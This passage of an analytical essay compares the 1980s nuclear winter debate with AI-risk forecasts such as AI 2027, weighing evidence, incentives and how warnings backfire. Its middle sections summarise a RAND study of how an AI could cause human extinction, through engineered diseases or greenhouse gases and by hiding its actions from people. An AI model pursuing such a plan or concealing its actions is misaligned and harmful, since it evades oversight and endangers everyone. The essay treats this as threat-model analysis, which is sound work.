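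In the newspaper, Seitz attributed Emanuel's signed comment to *Nature*, which made one scientist's opinion look like the journal's verdict. The copy on Seitz's website, *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), credits Emanuel. The site also reproduces a 2011 letter in which Seitz compared the mild cooling projected for a war between India and Pakistan with the 1983 figures for a superpower war. The smaller war would produce far less smoke, which accounts for much of the difference.

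### Politics on both sides

Campaigners valued nuclear winter partly because it came from scientists. The national coordinator of the freeze campaign told Time that nobody could dismiss the study as "the rhetoric of antinuke activists". Seitz also had political concerns, fearing that the Soviet Union would think NATO too frightened to use its nuclear weapons. The hostile article in *Reason* called the TTAPS study a "brilliant tour-de-force", then argued that nuclear winter strengthened the case for newer weapons and missile defence.

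Martin traced much of the dispute to disagreement over who had to prove what. Sagan's side thought it enough to show that the worst might happen. The critics expected Sagan's side to establish the most likely result with high certainty. Both could be right about the same evidence, because a 10 percent chance of a ruined harvest can justify a warning without justifying a prediction of famine.

Martin also found that many of the same people had taken the same sides in earlier disputes. Paul Ehrlich had warned about overpopulation, and John Maddox had long attacked environmental prophecies of doom. Emanuel welcomed the British cloud study as a move from advocacy to science, but one of its co-authors had belonged to a team that played down the environmental effects of Concorde. Martin did not think such histories made anyone wrong, but they are a reason to check the assumptions of a reassuring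 study as closely as those of an alarming one. Scouras and colleagues similarly think that some people embraced doubts about the science because they disliked the proposed policies.

### Schneider's double bind

Stephen Schneider, who had helped to soften the nuclear winter estimates, described the problem of public warnings in a 1989 interview about global warming. He felt bound as a scientist to include every doubt and qualification, but as a human being he also wanted to reduce the danger, which required public support and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements," he said, and mention few doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve, and said that each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, which he hoped meant being both.

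Critics often change the meaning of Schneider's passage by leaving out its last sentence. One version reproduced by the American Physical Society includes a bracketed sentence saying that scientists should consider stretching the truth. That sentence does not appear in the text quoted in *The Schneider Quote* (2009), a blog post that argues Schneider was attacking the "sound-bite system". This reading is a little generous, because the passage also says what scientists "have to" do, but it is much closer to the text than the claim that he recommended lying.

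Times Higher Education's *No grey areas in a green's world* reports that Schneider said he had meant the passage about scary scenarios as a caricature of dealing with the media. His own solution was to use metaphors that "convey both urgency and uncertainty" and to give the full qualifications in supporting articles and books.

The nuclear winter debate had already tested both parts of that advice. The phrase "nuclear autumn" conveyed the uncertainty but not the urgency, and many people stopped worrying about a cooling that could still destroy harvests. Sagan had also supplied fuller accounts in *Foreign Affairs* and *Science*, but these could not help people who read only his *Parade* article. That article gave the cold end of the range, so they came away with a different estimate as well as less detail.

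### The case for concrete stories about AI

In his 2021 forecast *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he makes his scenarios detailed because working out a concrete example can change a writer's mind about how plausible something is, and because most serious discussion of the future is too abstract. He said most authors start with an ending and work backwards, whereas he tried to write forwards, one year at a time. He and his colleagues later said they wanted *AI 2027* to describe a plausible path through the development of superintelligence, which very few people had tried to do.

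The case for concreteness is partly convincing. Critics could check the dates and numbers, and they found mistakes that would have gone unnoticed in a general warning about "advanced AI". But Inference Magazine wrote that the scenario read like "a backwards rationalisation for how a singularity could happen" (a singularity is runaway technological growth). The team had written the events in chronological order, but it also threw away complete drafts and started again, so the writers knew how earlier versions had ended.

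The reviewer also objected that a single storyline hides how unsure its authors are. Lifland's 80 percent range for the time needed to make automated coders cheap and fast enough ran from one month to four years. The supporting forecast included this range, but the story had to use a single date.

Readers disagree about what kind of claim the story makes. *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), a sceptical blog post, calls it a "sci-fi worst-case scenario" and says its authors did not necessarily intend a hard prediction, although they called it their "best guess". The post retells the deadly ending, moves it from 2030 to the mid-2030s, and leaves out the ending in which people stay in charge. A warning can therefore become more or less alarming as others repeat it, even if the original is clear. The blogger still thinks each basic element is plausible, rejects the idea that AI is all hype, and asks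 whether adding 20 years to the timetable would make anyone feel much better.

Other critics call such stories marketing, because a product that might end the world sounds like a good investment. This is a weak explanation of the *AI 2027* team's motives. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and exposed its use of agreements that stopped former employees from criticising it, and the story shows an AI company losing control of its product. But a warning can still help a company that its author opposes, because investors might remember the enormous revenue in the scenario more than the deaths.

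### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offered a competing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but took decades to do so. Companies must turn a new method into products, and other organisations must then reorganise their work around them, which is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control, and prefer policies that help society withstand many kinds of failure. They worry that drastic measures against superintelligence, such as restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

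The small effect of AI on overall economic growth and employment so far fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Its rapid progress in mathematics does not refute that view, because they distinguish what AI can do from how quickly people put it to use. Research inside an AI company is the hardest case for them, because a company that uses AI to build better AI does not have to wait for hospitals or banks to change how they work. If that feedback is strong, AI could become far more capable while the rest of the economy is still adopting older versions. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that even a very capable system needs access to the outside world before it can do much damage there.

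Vermeer's team at RAND examined that last step by asking whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. They hypothesized that no scenario would conclusively show an extinction threat, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread out. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. A disease would have to kill more than 99.99995 percent of 8 billion people to leave fewer than 4,000 alive.

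Vermeer and his colleagues could not rule out extinction. A combination of engineered diseases might kill nearly everyone it reached, though an AI would also have to find the communities that isolated themselves. A few hundred million tons of certain very powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. According to Vermeer, the AI would need to adopt extinction as a goal, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help or hide its actions, and keep operating without people. These conditions make extinction harder, but an AI capable enough to meet one would probably find the others easier too.

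### Could a warning about a race speed it up?

A story about an AI race can lead readers to believe that the winner takes everything. Inference Magazine's reviewer doubts that AI would give one country a decisive advantage, but notes that believing it might could be enough to start an arms race. The reviewer also thinks the scenario's officials are too cheerful about pulling ahead, because real governments would know how dangerous it is to make a nuclear-armed rival feel cornered. As an example of what fear of falling behind can lead to, the reviewer says Bertrand Russell once proposed threatening or even starting a war before the Soviet Union could build nuclear weapons.

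Sagan's warning carried less of this risk. He told governments that even a successful first strike might destroy the attacker, so there was nothing to win. *AI 2027* warns that racing could kill everyone, but it also says the technology would give enormous power to whoever managed to control it. An official who believes in the power but doubts the danger has a reason to go faster. Nobody has shown that the scenario had this effect, and the United States and China were already competing over AI. Still, writers who describe that power need to make the danger at least as believable.

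Even a warning about something that offers no reward can backfire. Sagan acknowledged that a country might move its missiles into cities and forests, so that any attack on them would cause a climatic catastrophe. He also acknowledged that a small nuclear power might build 500 to 2,000 warheads so that larger powers would take it seriously. He thought both unlikely, because they would make war more probable or more dangerous and other countries would object.

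### In what sense AI resembles nuclear winter

*Today's AI Threat*, an essay by security researchers Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack hosted by Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, compares AI directly with nuclear winter (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). The two were responding to a one-sentence statement of May 2023, in which hundreds of AI experts ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They thought the comparison with a sudden nuclear attack encouraged the all-or-nothing thinking that had made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

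They use "resembles" to mean that the harm would spread through connected global systems in complicated and uncertain ways. Their examples are AI-generated disinformation, political polarisation and fake media that weaken democracy, and they say all of these have already begun. They do not claim that AI would cause extinction, or that AI forecasts rest on the same kind of evidence as climate models. Later models showed that some of the 1983 estimates were exaggerated, but the comparison does not imply that the danger from AI has been exaggerated too.

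The comparison is useful because it draws attention to indirect harm. In the famine estimates, most victims of a nuclear winter die far from any explosion, and AI could also hurt people who never use it. But a nuclear winter has a sudden, obvious cause, and its later effects mostly follow from one measurable quantity, the soot in the upper atmosphere. Disinformation and polarisation have many causes and no comparable single measure. People also still thought in all-or-nothing terms after the nuclear winter hypothesis appeared. Sagan, for example, drew a threshold on his chart of the world's arsenals and called the region above it the "Doomsday Zone".

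### The two cases point by point

| | Nuclear winter | *AI 2027* and similar scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | Conditional on a nuclear war | Dated forecasts, some now conditional on nobody slowing AI down |
| Basis | Physical laws, applied to uncertain amounts of smoke | Trends in AI and spending, plus judgements about people and machines |
| Independent models | Several climate groups, often with shared smoke estimates | Few complete models, often with shared data or the same forecasters |
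| Access to data | Physics is public, targeting is secret, and few measurements of city smoke exist | Test scores are public, but companies keep much of the best evidence private |
| Interests of those warning | Many wanted nuclear disarmament | Many want slower or more closely supervised AI, and some have worked for AI companies |
| Interests of critics | Some defended nuclear policy or worked at weapons laboratories | Some have a financial stake in AI, and others want more attention to present harms |
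| What delay brings | Better evidence about fires and climate, but no test of a full war | Frequent evidence about pace, but perhaps little notice of a takeoff |
| What counts as failure | Realistic city fires would put too little soot in the stratosphere to cool the planet much | The dates pass without the predicted AI, though nobody slowed it down |

The most important difference in favour of the AI warnings is that companies are spending heavily to create the condition those warnings start from, AI systems that can do their own research. Governments, by contrast, have spent decades trying to avoid a nuclear war. The companies may not succeed, but success would not require an accident or a breakdown of deterrence.

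AI forecasts are also tested more often, and *AI 2027* has so far been more accurate than many of the more cautious forecasts. There is no comparable record for cities burned in a nuclear war, and the Kuwait oil fires tested only a small part of the nuclear winter theory.

Physics supports the case for nuclear winter. Anyone who doubts the estimated amount of soot can halve it and recalculate how much sunlight would get through. There is no established law for calculating how much faster research will go when AI improves, or for predicting what goals an AI will have. Soot also cools the ground without anyone intending it to, whereas all of the RAND team's extinction scenarios require an AI to pursue a difficult plan to the end. Even strong evidence that AI is improving quickly is little help in judging whether an AI would do that.

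The AI warnings are also harder to check, which counts against them, although the people making them are not to blame. Outside scientists could rerun the smoke calculation with their own assumptions, but they cannot do the same with research data that Anthropic has redacted. Secrecy also weakens the companies' reassurances, so it is a reason to be less certain both that AI is dangerous and that it is safe.

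People would also give up different things by acting on each warning. Nobody needs a nuclear war, although governments value nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Many people want the medicines and other benefits AI might bring. Vermeer therefore rejects shutting AI down to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe", but supports safety research, monitoring for pandemics and fewer nuclear weapons, which would help even if the AI danger proved small. His argument is stronger against a permanent ban than against a short pause, which would only delay the benefits.

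The effect of delay is harder to judge. In May 2026, more than 40 years after the *Parade* article, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reported that advanced climate models were still producing new insights. Researchers had time for that work only because no nuclear war happened. A month's wait brings much more evidence about AI than about nuclear winter, but the most informative evidence might come during a takeoff, when people would have the least time to use it.

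### What one case can show

Nuclear winter is a tempting comparison partly because people remember it as a frightening prediction that scientists later softened. Seitz grouped it with other alarms that he thought had failed. Someone defending such warnings could cite the ozone layer. Paul Crutzen helped show in the early 1970s that gases from human activity could damage it, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone. He also helped start the research on nuclear winter. His record was still mixed, because he was wrong about the smoke from Kuwait.

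A simple calculation shows how little one case can add. Suppose a reader has no idea what share of vivid scientific warnings are exaggerated, and treats every share from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Before seeing any cases, the reader should give the next warning a 50 percent chance of being exaggerated. After one exaggerated warning chosen at random, a standard rule gives

(1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2) = 2/3, or about 67 percent

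If someone chose the case because it was exaggerated, it provides no new evidence, and the estimate stays at 50 percent. Nuclear winter is also not a clear example of exaggeration, because the 1983 study overestimated the cold but underestimated how long a milder cooling could last, and scientists still disagree about the smoke.

A single case can still show that something is possible. In 1983 several groups agreed mainly because they had used similar smoke estimates, which is a reason to check where the inputs come from when several AI forecasts agree. The later history also shows that an estimate can fall a long way and still predict a disaster. Finding out how often either happens would require a larger set of warnings, chosen before anyone knows how they turned out.
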